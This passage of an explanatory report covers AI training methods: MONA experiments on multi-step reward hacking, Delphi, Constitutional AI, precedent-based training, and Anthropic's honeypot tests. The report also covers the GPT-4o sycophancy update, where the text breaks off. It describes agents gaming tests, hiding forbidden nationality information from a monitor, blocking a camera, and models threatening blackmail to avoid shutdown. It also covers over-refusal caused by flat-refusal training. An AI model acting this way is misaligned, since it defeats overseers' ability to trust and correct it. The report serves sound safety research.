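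Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more training reward than the MONA agents but did worse on the hidden tests. A developer who saw only the training reward would have chosen the wrong agent. Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, so MONA's success can't be explained by its agents never finding it.

The result arises partly because the rating of the tests counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose the rater gives thorough tests 0.9 and ten copies of a trivial test 0.8, and the agent's program will pass 70% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. In ordinary training, the thorough tests earn a total of 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 and the trivial ones earn 0.08 + 1 = 1.08, so training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step only on the rating, which is 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough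 tests.

The ordinary agent also received a rating for each step, as in process supervision, but still learned the hack. Rating individual steps is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of hacking if training adds the ratings together.

Trivial tests can be correct, however, so it isn't obvious why the rater should have preferred thorough ones. Daniel Filan raised this with one of MONA's developers in a 2025 podcast interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner replied that the rater probably favoured thorough tests a little, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run the experiment with a rater that looked at correctness alone. With such a rater, MONA would have given the agent no reason either to write trivial tests or to avoid them. Filan suspected that a model might then write them anyway, since they are the shortest.

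Lindner thought the imperfect rater was a fair stand-in for a person who can't judge tests very well but finds ten identical ones odd. This seems reasonable. The owner of the printing firm similarly gives a low rating to a payment arrangement she can't see the point of. But this means MONA needs an overseer who at least slightly prefers the better action. If the overseer rates the first step of a hack as highly as a good first step, what the agent learns will depend on its existing habits.

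### A loan decision without nationality

In the second task, the agent decided whether to accept imaginary applications for a $5,000 loan. The agent was supposed to ignore applicants' nationality, but Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data to make nationality very useful. They first labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then reversed a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. An agent could therefore match the label 70% of the time using cash flow and 100% using nationality.

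The agent first wrote a summary of the application. A monitor, again a copy of Gemini, read the summary and deducted up to 1 for mentioning or hinting at nationality. The agent then decided from the summary, without seeing the application again, and received a reward of 1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. An agent that relied on cash flow alone would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

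In five runs of each method, the MONA agents reached roughly this level. The ordinary agents did much better, which they could not have done without using nationality. Yet the monitor deducted less than 0.002 on average from either kind of agent, so it did not detect the forbidden information that the ordinary agents had passed on in their summaries.

To confirm this, the researchers switched the nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the correct answer. The ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, while the MONA agents' reward hardly changed.

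Another experiment tested whether the hack really took two steps by giving the agents' summaries to an unchanged copy of Gemini and letting it decide. Early in training, the ordinary agents had little advantage over this copy. Their summaries pushed any reader towards the right answer, which takes little coordination. By the end, the agents used their own summaries much better than the copy did, so they had learned to write and read them in a coordinated way.

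The monitor had less effect than one might expect. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed it, so that the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, and that this affected what it tried during training. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a similar result with a 7-billion-parameter chat model, which researchers rewarded for simple biases in loan decisions, such as approving all Canadian applicants. The model came to decide entirely by attributes such as nationality or gender, but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning. So if an agent's reasoning doesn't mention nationality, a developer can't conclude that nationality played no part in its decisions.

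MONA's success in this task may also be more fragile than it looks from the scores. Its agents have no incentive to put nationality into a summary, but a summary might reveal it by accident. The reward for the decision would then teach the agent to use the clue. When Filan raised this, Lindner guessed that it might happen with stronger training. Nationality in this task is either English or Welsh, so it is much easier to reveal by accident than something more complicated.

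The first reward also did not encourage useful summaries. Lindner thought the agents still wrote useful ones because the applications were short and the summaries could repeat nearly all the relevant facts. He expected MONA to do less well with a long application and a strict length limit, unless the overseer also rated whether the summary contained what a decision-maker would need.

### A box in front of the camera

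The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place in a simulated world of sixteen squares, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, up to 50 steps.

The flaw is that the agent can push a box into the camera's line of sight, put the other box in the hole without ending the attempt, and then push in the first box too. The agent would earn 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 for an intended solution that takes 6 steps and 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 for a hack that takes 20 steps.

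The reward for a box arrives only when the box falls into the hole, so a myopic agent needs something else to guide its earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from how well an agent that always behaved as intended would do from each position. Blocking the camera would not help such an agent, so a move that blocks the camera earns no extra approval.

In this small world, the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look, from one, as in MONA, to fifty, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. With accurate approval, an agent trained to look one step ahead pushed a single box into the hole. As the researchers increased the number of steps, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took few steps and eventually from most others.

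In a variation with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed up to three of them to block the camera. The longer the hack took to prepare, the further ahead the agent could look without learning it. A developer could use this to give an agent more freedom, but would have to know how long the shortest hack takes. Farquhar and colleagues recommend estimating that length cautiously.

They also tested inaccurate approval by adding random errors to the forecasts. With large errors, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed at the task. Looking further ahead compensated for the errors, and there was still a range of horizons long enough for the task but too short for the hack. Lindner told Filan that this range was fairly wide, roughly five to fifteen steps, and that errors did much less damage than he had expected.

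Without any approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very inaccurate approval. This fits the idea that the short horizon provides most of the protection against hacking, while approval makes the agent competent. It also shows that bad approval can be worse for safety than none.

Lindner acknowledged that random errors are a mild test. Preparing a hack takes a particular sequence of unusual moves, and random errors are unlikely to favour all of them, though a consistent bias could. He considered it an open question whether people have biases that happen to reward the first steps of a hack. He expected that they mostly don't, and hoped people would correct their biases once someone pointed them out.

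Most of these results were calculated exactly, which is possible only in a very small world. Farquhar and colleagues therefore repeated the basic comparison with neural networks that learned by trial and error. On average over ten runs of each method, MONA agents learned to push in one box and ordinary agents learned to block the camera.

Another experiment used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The agent stopped doing this and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. This is useful evidence because MONA also affects which actions an agent tries, so an agent might avoid a hack only because it never discovers it. This agent was already using the hack when MONA training began, so that can't explain its change in behaviour.

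### When ratings include simulated outcomes

The most important result for the theory came from a change to the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the model that judged the summary with an unchanging copy of the agent. The copy used the summary to make the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's rating. Training remained myopic, so the agent's own later decision did not affect the reward for its summary.

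The agent quickly learned to write summaries that steered the copy. Switching an applicant's nationality changed the outcome again, as it had under ordinary training. This did not happen when a language model judged the summaries instead.

The copy already responded to a summary's wording, so the agent only had to find wording that led the copy to the right answer. The rating then rewarded the agent for this whether or not anyone understood why the summary worked, as the control-incentive theorem predicts.

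The experiment is the best evidence for the rule that a rating must not depend on how an action turned out. The ratings that programs compute for steps in mathematics also break this rule, but with less risk, because a wrong line of algebra is seldom a way to manipulate whoever finishes the calculation.

The agent's incentives also depend on how the rest of the task is simulated. If the overseer finishes the task herself in a simulation, the agent can learn only the tricks that she might complete without noticing. If the agent itself finishes the task in a perfect simulation, its incentives are much the same as under ordinary training. An imperfect simulation is slightly safer, because the agent gains nothing from tricks that depend on details the simulation leaves out.

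The overseer's own forecast of outcomes can also influence a rating, without any software simulation. Filan pointed out that an overseer who doesn't see how a strange plan will earn a high reward has no reason to approve it. If she foresees both the reward and the bad means the agent will use to get it, she will disapprove. But she may foresee the good result without noticing the bad means, and so approve the plan.

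Suppose the invoice assistant proposes handing old debts to a collection agency that keeps a share of what it recovers. The owner correctly expects the money to arrive and rates the proposal 0.9. She doesn't know that the agency collects by threatening people. Filan's example was an AI that sets up another system, such as a computer program or a company, to pursue a goal. The overseer can tell that this system will achieve its goal, but not how.

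Lindner answered that an overseer who approves such a plan is really approving its outcome in advance, which designers should avoid. He had no general method for avoiding it, but found it hard to think of plausible cases in which someone accurately predicts a result but not how it will come about. Such cases may be fairly common, since managers often delegate work, as in the collection agency example, because they trust the result and don't want to supervise the methods. The owner could give a low rating to any proposal whose methods she doesn't know, though she would lose some useful help.

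### Replacing the perfect overseer

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a calculation that already contained the solution, and real overseers have nothing like this. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, began to test more realistic approval in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, published in March 2026.

Heath first confirmed the original contrast in the data that Google DeepMind had released, without retraining the agents. He then replaced the perfect approval with a learned overseer made of two simple statistical models. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to an attempt that would end as intended, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack. The action's rating was the first estimate minus the second, so estimates of 0.6 and 0.1 gave a rating of 0.5.

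| Training | Steps of training | Hacked | Behaved as intended | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | about 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval (released data) | about 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA, best learned overseer (pilot run) | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence that approval prevents reward hacking, because the agent had barely begun to learn. It trained for 1,536 steps, about 1/650 as many as in the original experiment and enough for only about thirty attempts of the full 50 steps. Its average score by the intended measure was −0.363, not far from the −0.5 it would get by wandering around for 50 steps without scoring. The agent usually couldn't push even one box into a hole, so it was unlikely to manage the hack, which requires blocking a camera and then pushing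 in two.

Heath gives the same explanation and adds that the learned overseer may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. He trained it on only 512 examples in the best run. With more training, the agent might become competent and remain safe, or it might find errors in the learned overseer and start to exploit them. Most of the pilot results also come from single runs, so another run with the same settings could give different results.

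The experiment therefore doesn't show that MONA is safe with an imperfect learned overseer, or that such an overseer necessarily makes the agent less capable. Heath published the code and settings, so other researchers could repeat the comparison with a million steps and several runs of each kind. The result would be especially interesting because this overseer learns from how earlier attempts ended, so its ratings again include some information about outcomes.

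### Single-step hacks and move 37

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacks. A chatbot can win approval with a single reply that agrees with a user's mistaken belief, so MONA cannot prevent sycophancy. In the coding task, the agents sometimes wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This takes only one step once the tests exist, so myopic training did not discourage it, though the penalty on long programs did.

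Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, because an agent with many steps has more ways to mislead its overseer and can gradually reach situations that no human has seen before. They call this a pragmatic argument. It depends on how much the agent can do in one step. An hour of unsupervised work on a computer could count as one step, and a capable agent can do a lot of harm in that time.

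Someone therefore has to decide how much an agent may do between ratings. Lindner suggested to Filan that developers choose the longest step in which they don't think the model could cause a catastrophe or make a plan they could not undo. For example, an overseer might rate whether a research agent's approach is sensible after an hour of work, instead of rewarding the result after a day. Better tools for checking the work would allow longer steps. The safe length might be very short for a system far more capable than people, but nobody knows how short.

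The other main drawback of MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues illustrate with AlphaGo's move 37, is that it can prevent an agent from learning good strategies that people don't understand. In Go, this would have no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly and a strange move that wins is a good move. But when a reward may be wrong, a strange strategy that earns a lot of it might be brilliant or might be a hack, and people may be unable to tell which, so MONA gives up some brilliant strategies to avoid the hacks.

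Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that AlphaGo's move 37 was a good example. Lee Sedol thought about it for a long time rather than dismissing it as a mistake, and commentators seemed to make some sense of it. Filan suspected that a top professional in 2016 might have rated the move highly, although a strong amateur would not have. Some openings discovered by Go programs are better examples, because people could see their point only after several more moves.

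Lindner agreed that MONA would miss some exceptional moves, but thought it might still play well beyond human level, especially if a team of experts had time to debate each move. He compared this to supervising students, whose research proposals he can often recognise as excellent even though he would never have thought of them.

Filan suggested testing how much MONA limits performance by training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a good amateur, then seeing how far the new program surpasses its overseer. If it became only slightly better, MONA would be a precaution that greatly limits performance. If it reached professional strength, the result would give much better support to the argument that judging is easier than inventing. Go would be a convenient test because other programs can measure a player's strength accurately.

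### Advice for developers and later tests

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, which they thought were too weak, and did too little that was dangerous, to justify giving up performance. Developers could still watch for reward hacking and correct the reward when they found it. The researchers expected this to become harder as agents took on work with vaguer goals and learned to influence the evidence people use to judge them.

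They made an exception for systems whose developers use a monitor's output as part of the reward. In their example, an agent that is supposed to make money with a computer starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers penalise the agent whenever the scanner flags its code, ordinary training may teach it to disguise the code. An agent trained with MONA has no such incentive, because disguising the code doesn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

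Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. The loan task supports part of this warning, since the ordinary agents used nationality without the monitor noticing. But it doesn't show that the monitor caused the agents to conceal nationality, because they also did so when the researchers accidentally rewarded them for mentioning it.

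One task produced no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this during training and earned more when they did, but they never adopted it consistently. In the end they bid up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Because ordinary training produced no stable hack, the researchers could not tell whether MONA would have prevented one.

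MONA succeeded on tasks where ordinary training reliably found a hack. These results show that MONA can prevent such hacks, but not how often they would arise in an agent built for practical use. In both language-model tasks an attempt took only two steps, and the task with longer attempts was set in a world of sixteen squares.

In April 2025, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* included myopic training with approval among its possible safety methods. According to the paper, myopic training reduces performance, and a very powerful agent could still exploit approval. The paper also cites the MONA experiments in describing the method as a notable exception to the lack of testing in frontier AI systems. That description is rather generous, since the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was smaller and cheaper than Google's best model.

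Lindner told Filan that a realistic demonstration was the main thing the project had failed to achieve. The team had begun with more complicated tasks, but the language-model agents of the time performed too poorly on them for reinforcement learning to work, with or without MONA. By the time of the interview, he expected such experiments to be much easier. He suggested that researchers start with a task for which they actually want the best possible agent, then look for the kind of approval that works best for it.

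No one appears to have published a comparison of MONA with ordinary training on a larger language model yet. A good comparison would need tasks with many steps and, as in the coding experiment, a reliable measure of success that is not used in training. It would also need some human overseers, because people's mistakes are less random than the errors in Camera Dropbox.

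## Experiments comparing example judgements with written principles in training language models

The owner of the printing firm could give a language model thousands of her verdicts on emails, or a page of principles, and see which produced the better assistant. Researchers have run similar experiments on everyday moral questions and on requests that a chatbot should refuse. Few separate the two methods cleanly, because the verdicts often contain principles, and someone always has to apply the principles to cases.

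### A model trained on 1.7 million judgements

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, learned from examples. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that they trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans. A user types in a situation and Delphi replies with a short verdict. For example, it replies that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

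Jiang and colleagues took the idea for Delphi from Rawls's 1951 method of looking for the pattern behind people's verdicts. They thought AI systems would struggle to apply abstract rules that conflict, and they wanted to rely on their own moral views as little as possible. But Delphi's crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, mostly judged brief descriptions, which fall well short of what Rawls required. Delphi also predicts verdicts without stating the principles Rawls hoped to find.

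Many of the judgements used to train Delphi were themselves very small principles. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a collection that contains 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 situations, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). One such rule might be that it is rude to talk loudly in a library. Jiang and colleagues produced more examples from these rules by rewording them, negating them and adding circumstances.

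Crowdworkers agreed with 92.8% of Delphi's answers to new questions from the same collection. GPT-4, a general-purpose model with no special training for the test, scored 79.5%. An older model, GPT-3, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples, so some of Delphi's lead probably came from learning what kind of answer the crowdworkers expected. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training data, fewer than 2,000 judgements, and the rest of the data added about six percentage points. This is encouraging for an overseer who can rate only a small sample, as long as new cases resemble the ones she has rated.

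Delphi gave bad answers to unusual questions. Visitors to its website easily obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Its answers also classed spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as acceptable, and as unacceptable only at $15 billion. Within days the website carried a disclaimer.

Jiang and colleagues later measured Delphi's biases by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the roughly 8,000 statements, and about 6% of those about rich or poor people. When the researchers added "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", it rejected only 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore reflect how the world treats poor people, rather than a judgement about how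 it should treat them.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that the project confused describing moral views with giving moral guidance. Delphi's developers described it as a model of people's moral views, but a system that answers "it's wrong" is telling its user what to do. Delphi also has to give one verdict where a survey could record that people disagree. Talat and colleagues further objected that averaging opinions cannot replace the debates in which people revise them, that short descriptions leave out circumstances, and that nobody can hold Delphi responsible for its answers. Some of those answers were not about morality, such as that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy.

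The objection about averaging hardly applies to the owner of the printing firm, because she is the only judge of her emails. The objection about missing circumstances would apply if she scored drafts without reading the customer's file.

Jiang and colleagues agreed that examples were not enough. They collected about 200,000 more judgements on questions from the public website, many of them about race and gender, which reduced the share of rights that Delphi rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid that splits a situation into parts, judges each part using both Delphi and ten written principles, such as "do not kill", and looks for the overall verdict that best resolves the contradictions. The hybrid scored 3.7% higher than Delphi on morally loaded trick questions and 2.0% lower on ordinary ones. The principles helped most where Delphi had few good examples.

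Delphi judges actions but doesn't take any. In the experiment closest to approval-directed training, Jiang and colleagues had another model propose sentences for a story and used Delphi to pick the most morally positive ones. Human readers scored the 100 resulting stories 12% to 31% higher for kindness, fairness and similar qualities than stories written by the best alternative methods, and found the writing no worse.

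### Sixteen principles and a model to apply them

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to make a chatbot harmless without collecting any human judgements about harm. They instead used sixteen written principles, which they called a constitution, and a few worked examples of how to apply them.

The training has two stages. In the first, a chatbot answers a harmful request, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers show the chatbot a randomly chosen principle and have it criticise and rewrite its answer. They then train a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model writes two answers to each request, and another model picks the better one according to a randomly chosen principle. The researchers train a reward model on these choices, and the rest follows RLHF.

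Crowdworkers who talked to the resulting chatbots found them less harmful than chatbots trained on human verdicts about harm. The new chatbots were also almost never evasive, whereas the older ones often refused to discuss sensitive subjects. But the comparison was not entirely fair. Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer an answer that explained the chatbot's objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The people whose verdicts trained the older chatbots had been asked only which answer was more harmful or more harmless, so they had probably rewarded evasiveness. Better instructions might have closed part of the gap.

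Constitutional AI still relied on judgements of particular cases. A model applied the written principles in 182,831 comparisons between answers. The method is in effect a form of approval-directed training in which the overseer is a model that consults the principles before each rating. It still depended on people to judge helpfulness, for which Bai and colleagues used 135,296 human comparisons.

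Too much training with this overseer made chatbots harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. An advantage of written principles is that changing one sentence can improve thousands of ratings, although a badly worded sentence can also make thousands worse.

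### One general principle or twenty specific ones

If a model can apply principles, developers have to decide how detailed to make them. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared two constitutions. One had twenty principles against five specific faults, such as expressing a desire for power or for self-preservation. The other stated in nine ways that an AI should do what is best for humanity. For the cleanest comparison, the researchers trained both reward models on the same questions and pairs of answers, so only the constitution differed.

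Kundu and colleagues tested the reward models on nine sets of 1,000 questions, each with a risky answer and a harmless one. On some faults, the model based on the general constitution did nearly as well as the one based on the specific constitution. It was weak on claims that an AI has a right to define its own identity, where it favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They thought the connection between such claims and the good of humanity might be too loose for the model to detect.

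The general constitution worked for these faults only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It did much worse in the next largest, which had 52 billion. Smaller models could still use it to recognise more ordinary kinds of harm. A principle as broad as "do what's best for humanity" leaves the model to work out almost everything about how to apply it, so a weak model needs more guidance.

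The largest model trained on the general constitution was better at recognising ordinary harm than a model of the same size trained on human verdicts. This is one of the few direct comparisons between verdicts and principles, but the human verdicts covered helpfulness as well as harm, and training for helpfulness tends to make models more willing to go along with harmful requests.

Kundu and colleagues warned that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. If the owner of the printing firm tells her assistant only to do what is best for the business, it has to decide for itself how much the flooded bookshop's goodwill is worth. She could easily read that principle, but she could predict little of the assistant's behaviour from it.

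### Detailed rules or simple rules with cases

OpenAI moved towards more detailed rules with deliberative alignment, introduced by its researchers in 2024. As Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, developers write a detailed safety specification and have a model reason about requests while it is shown the relevant rules. They then train a model on the best examples without showing it the rules, so that it learns to reason from them by itself before answering. *STAR-1* (2025) applies the same idea with eight policies, each of which gives the objective for one category of harm and rules for responding.

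Jin and colleagues suspected that long lists of rules make models rigid. For example, a model that follows a rule against helping with any cyberattack would refuse to help a teacher with an assignment in which students attack a simple website set up for the purpose. The researchers compared detailed rules with a few simple ones, such as respecting social norms and the law, accompanied by example cases. They trained two small models on 500 examples of each kind and measured how often disguised harmful requests succeeded. In the PAIR attack, an attacker keeps rephrasing the request, and in PAP, the attacker tries to persuade the model by misrepresenting the purpose.

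| Training | Llama 3, PAIR | Llama 3, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Simple rules with cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| Flat refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |

Cases did better than detailed rules in every column, by 1 to 9 percentage points. They also left the models more willing to answer harmless requests. Training on flat refusals stopped more attacks in three of the four columns, but it also taught the models to refuse many harmless requests.

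The results favour adding cases to short rules over writing longer rules. They don't show that cases work without rules, since Jin and colleagues gave the models both rules and cases. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the models further on simple rules with cases, which cut PAIR's success against Llama 3 to 20.4% without making the model refuse more harmless requests. But they did not try this with detailed rules, so the improvement may have come from the training method.

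Both models had only 8 billion parameters, and Kundu and colleagues' results suggest that small models are poor at applying principles. Adding instructions to the prompt, without extra training, made Llama 3 easier to attack. The PAIR attack's success rate rose from 44.4% to 78.3% with detailed rules and to 72.2% with simple rules and cases. The same instructions made Deepthought, which reasons before it answers, considerably safer.

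Longer rules did help in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which tested how often a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with human judgements about safety. Agreement averaged 58.6% with no constitution and 84.3% with the best one, which had 128 lines and about 300,000 characters. Under normal conditions the model scored 83.6% without a constitution, so most of the gain must have come from the adversarial half of the test. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the model was asked a vaguer question when it had no constitution.

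### Actions with and without reasons

By 2026, leading developers were combining principles with examples. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, includes worked examples of good and bad answers. Anthropic trains Claude on documents about its constitution and conversations that show how to apply it, and also uses reinforcement learning in varied situations.

Written principles leave many cases open. Anthropic generated more than 300,000 questions that forced models from four companies to choose between values, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the models' published specifications. The models also tended to prioritize different values.

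The most informative comparison so far comes from Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude from misbehaving in tests called honeypots, which offer a model a chance to reach its goal by unethical means. In one honeypot, an AI learns from company emails that an employee named Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

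| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good actions in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

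The examples in the second row all showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the tests, yet they reduced misbehaviour by only seven percentage points. To produce the examples in the third row, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, such as to be honest, explain its reasoning openly and respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training the new model on the answers. The AI behaved well in both sets, but in the third row's examples, which worked better, it was more likely to explain why. The difference in results remained when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with equal numbers of examples.

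The advice in the fifth row was quite unlike the tests, because a person, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk it through. To write this material, Claude invented a dilemma related to one section of the constitution, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer while consulting that section. Without the rewriting, the advice was almost useless for training.

A model trained on the advice also generalised better, doing best overall in a broader automated test of misconduct. Training directly on honeypots had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This is some evidence that a model can learn the right verdicts on its training cases and extend them wrongly.

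These results show that the model learned much more from cases when the answers explained the reasons. They don't show that principles work better than cases, since all the training used particular situations. The training also wasn't approval-directed, because the model mostly learned by imitating examples, although Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same situations had similar effects.

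The researchers also tried selecting training examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, and this worked even worse than choosing examples in which the AI behaved well. They think the reward model judged proper behaviour poorly in such situations. It had been trained on ordinary conversations, so it was a learned overseer judging cases unlike those in its training.

To apply the lesson, the owner of the printing firm could ask her assistant to explain each draft, then rate the explanation along with the email. A high score would then reward the assistant for waiting because the shop had flooded, not just for waiting. But the assistant might learn to write pleasing explanations that have little to do with its choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat (2026) found a similar problem in more than 600 answers by 13 language models to six classic moral dilemmas. Some models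 systematically gave moral reasons that did not match the action they chose. Kutasov and colleagues avoided being misled this way by measuring what Claude did.

The researchers also tried teaching the constitution without any conversations to imitate. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The stories are also examples, but the narrator explains what the character is thinking.

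Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, concludes that teaching principles can be more effective than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. It reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did up to 96% of the time. But Haiku 4.5's perfect score is less impressive because it had trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic has also reported other unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their method would prevent reward hacking if the rewards encouraged it, so teaching a model good reasons does not remove the need for safeguards such as MONA.

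Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model predicted ethical judgements better when its training also included the broad moral concern behind each one. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes training models to reason about whatever principles they are given. On principles absent from training, judges preferred these models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with models that only had the principles in their instructions. Against models told to reflect on the principles step by step, the figures were 66.8% to 86.9%. Models therefore seem able to learn to follow principles and to apply that skill to new ones, but this test measured only how well they followed a principle, not whether the principle was good.

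### Finding the principles behind the verdicts

An overseer who has already given thousands of verdicts may be able to use both example judgements and written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how to derive a short list of principles from people's choices between pairs of answers. A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices. A program then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group and tests how well each remaining principle predicts the choices. The paper measures success by agreement, the percentage of the original choices that a model reproduces when it follows the list.

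Suppose the owner has chosen one draft from each of 100 pairs. The program proposes the principle "select the more polite email", which matches 80 of her choices. Most of the 20 failures involve customers who have already broken two promises to pay. A later version of the method, in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), has a language model compare such failures with the successes and add a condition or exception, which philosophers would call specification. The principle might become "select the more polite email unless the customer has broken two promises", and match 92 of her choices.

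Unlike training on scores alone, a list like this puts the principles in writing, so the owner can spot a mistake such as a rule to be firmer with customers who write poor English. But she has to reject the rule herself. The program treats her choices as correct and changes only the principles, whereas reflective equilibrium would revise both.

A principle that matches her choices may still not state her reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a single choice may have several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. If the owner prefers a short, friendly reminder to a long, stern one, she may care about length, tone or both. More choices would help only if they included short, stern emails and long, friendly ones. Asking her why would be quicker, though people aren't always right about their own reasons.

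### Deciding by precedent

Lawyers have long used precedents alongside rules, and some researchers want AI systems to do the same. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), Chen and Zhang proposed that a person or model making a decision should look up similar past cases, choose the ones that apply and decide accordingly. *Case Repositories* (2023) describes how experts, members of the public and language models could build such a collection together. The collection is intended to complement a constitution, not replace one.

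*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), whose author has since started working with that team, argues that detailed examples can guide a model more precisely than an abstract principle, whose application is hard to predict. People who disagree about principles might also agree on enough cases to build a useful collection of them, as Sunstein thought judges could. The argument assumes that a model will draw the right lesson from a precedent.

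That assumption failed in a test from November 2026. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) examined models that had to approve or deny requests under written rules, with similar past cases to consult. When the past cases came without their decisions, all six Claude and GPT models in the comparison approved fewer requests after reading cases that deserved approval than after reading cases that deserved denial. One possible explanation is that an ordinary request looks weaker beside a strong one. The recorded decisions had a separate effect, which varied in size between models. So if the owner shows her assistant a file in which a flooded customer clearly deserved more time, she can't assume that it will be more lenient with the next customer.

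## What approval does in deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the cases, the judges and the form of the ratings. Companies also collect approval from people using their products, on a far larger scale. Observing these products can show that a failure occurs under ordinary conditions, but it gives weaker evidence of the cause, because a company usually changes several things at once and cannot rerun the same week without one of the changes.

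### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

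OpenAI trained its updates on examples of ideal answers and then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These reflected, among other things, whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data.

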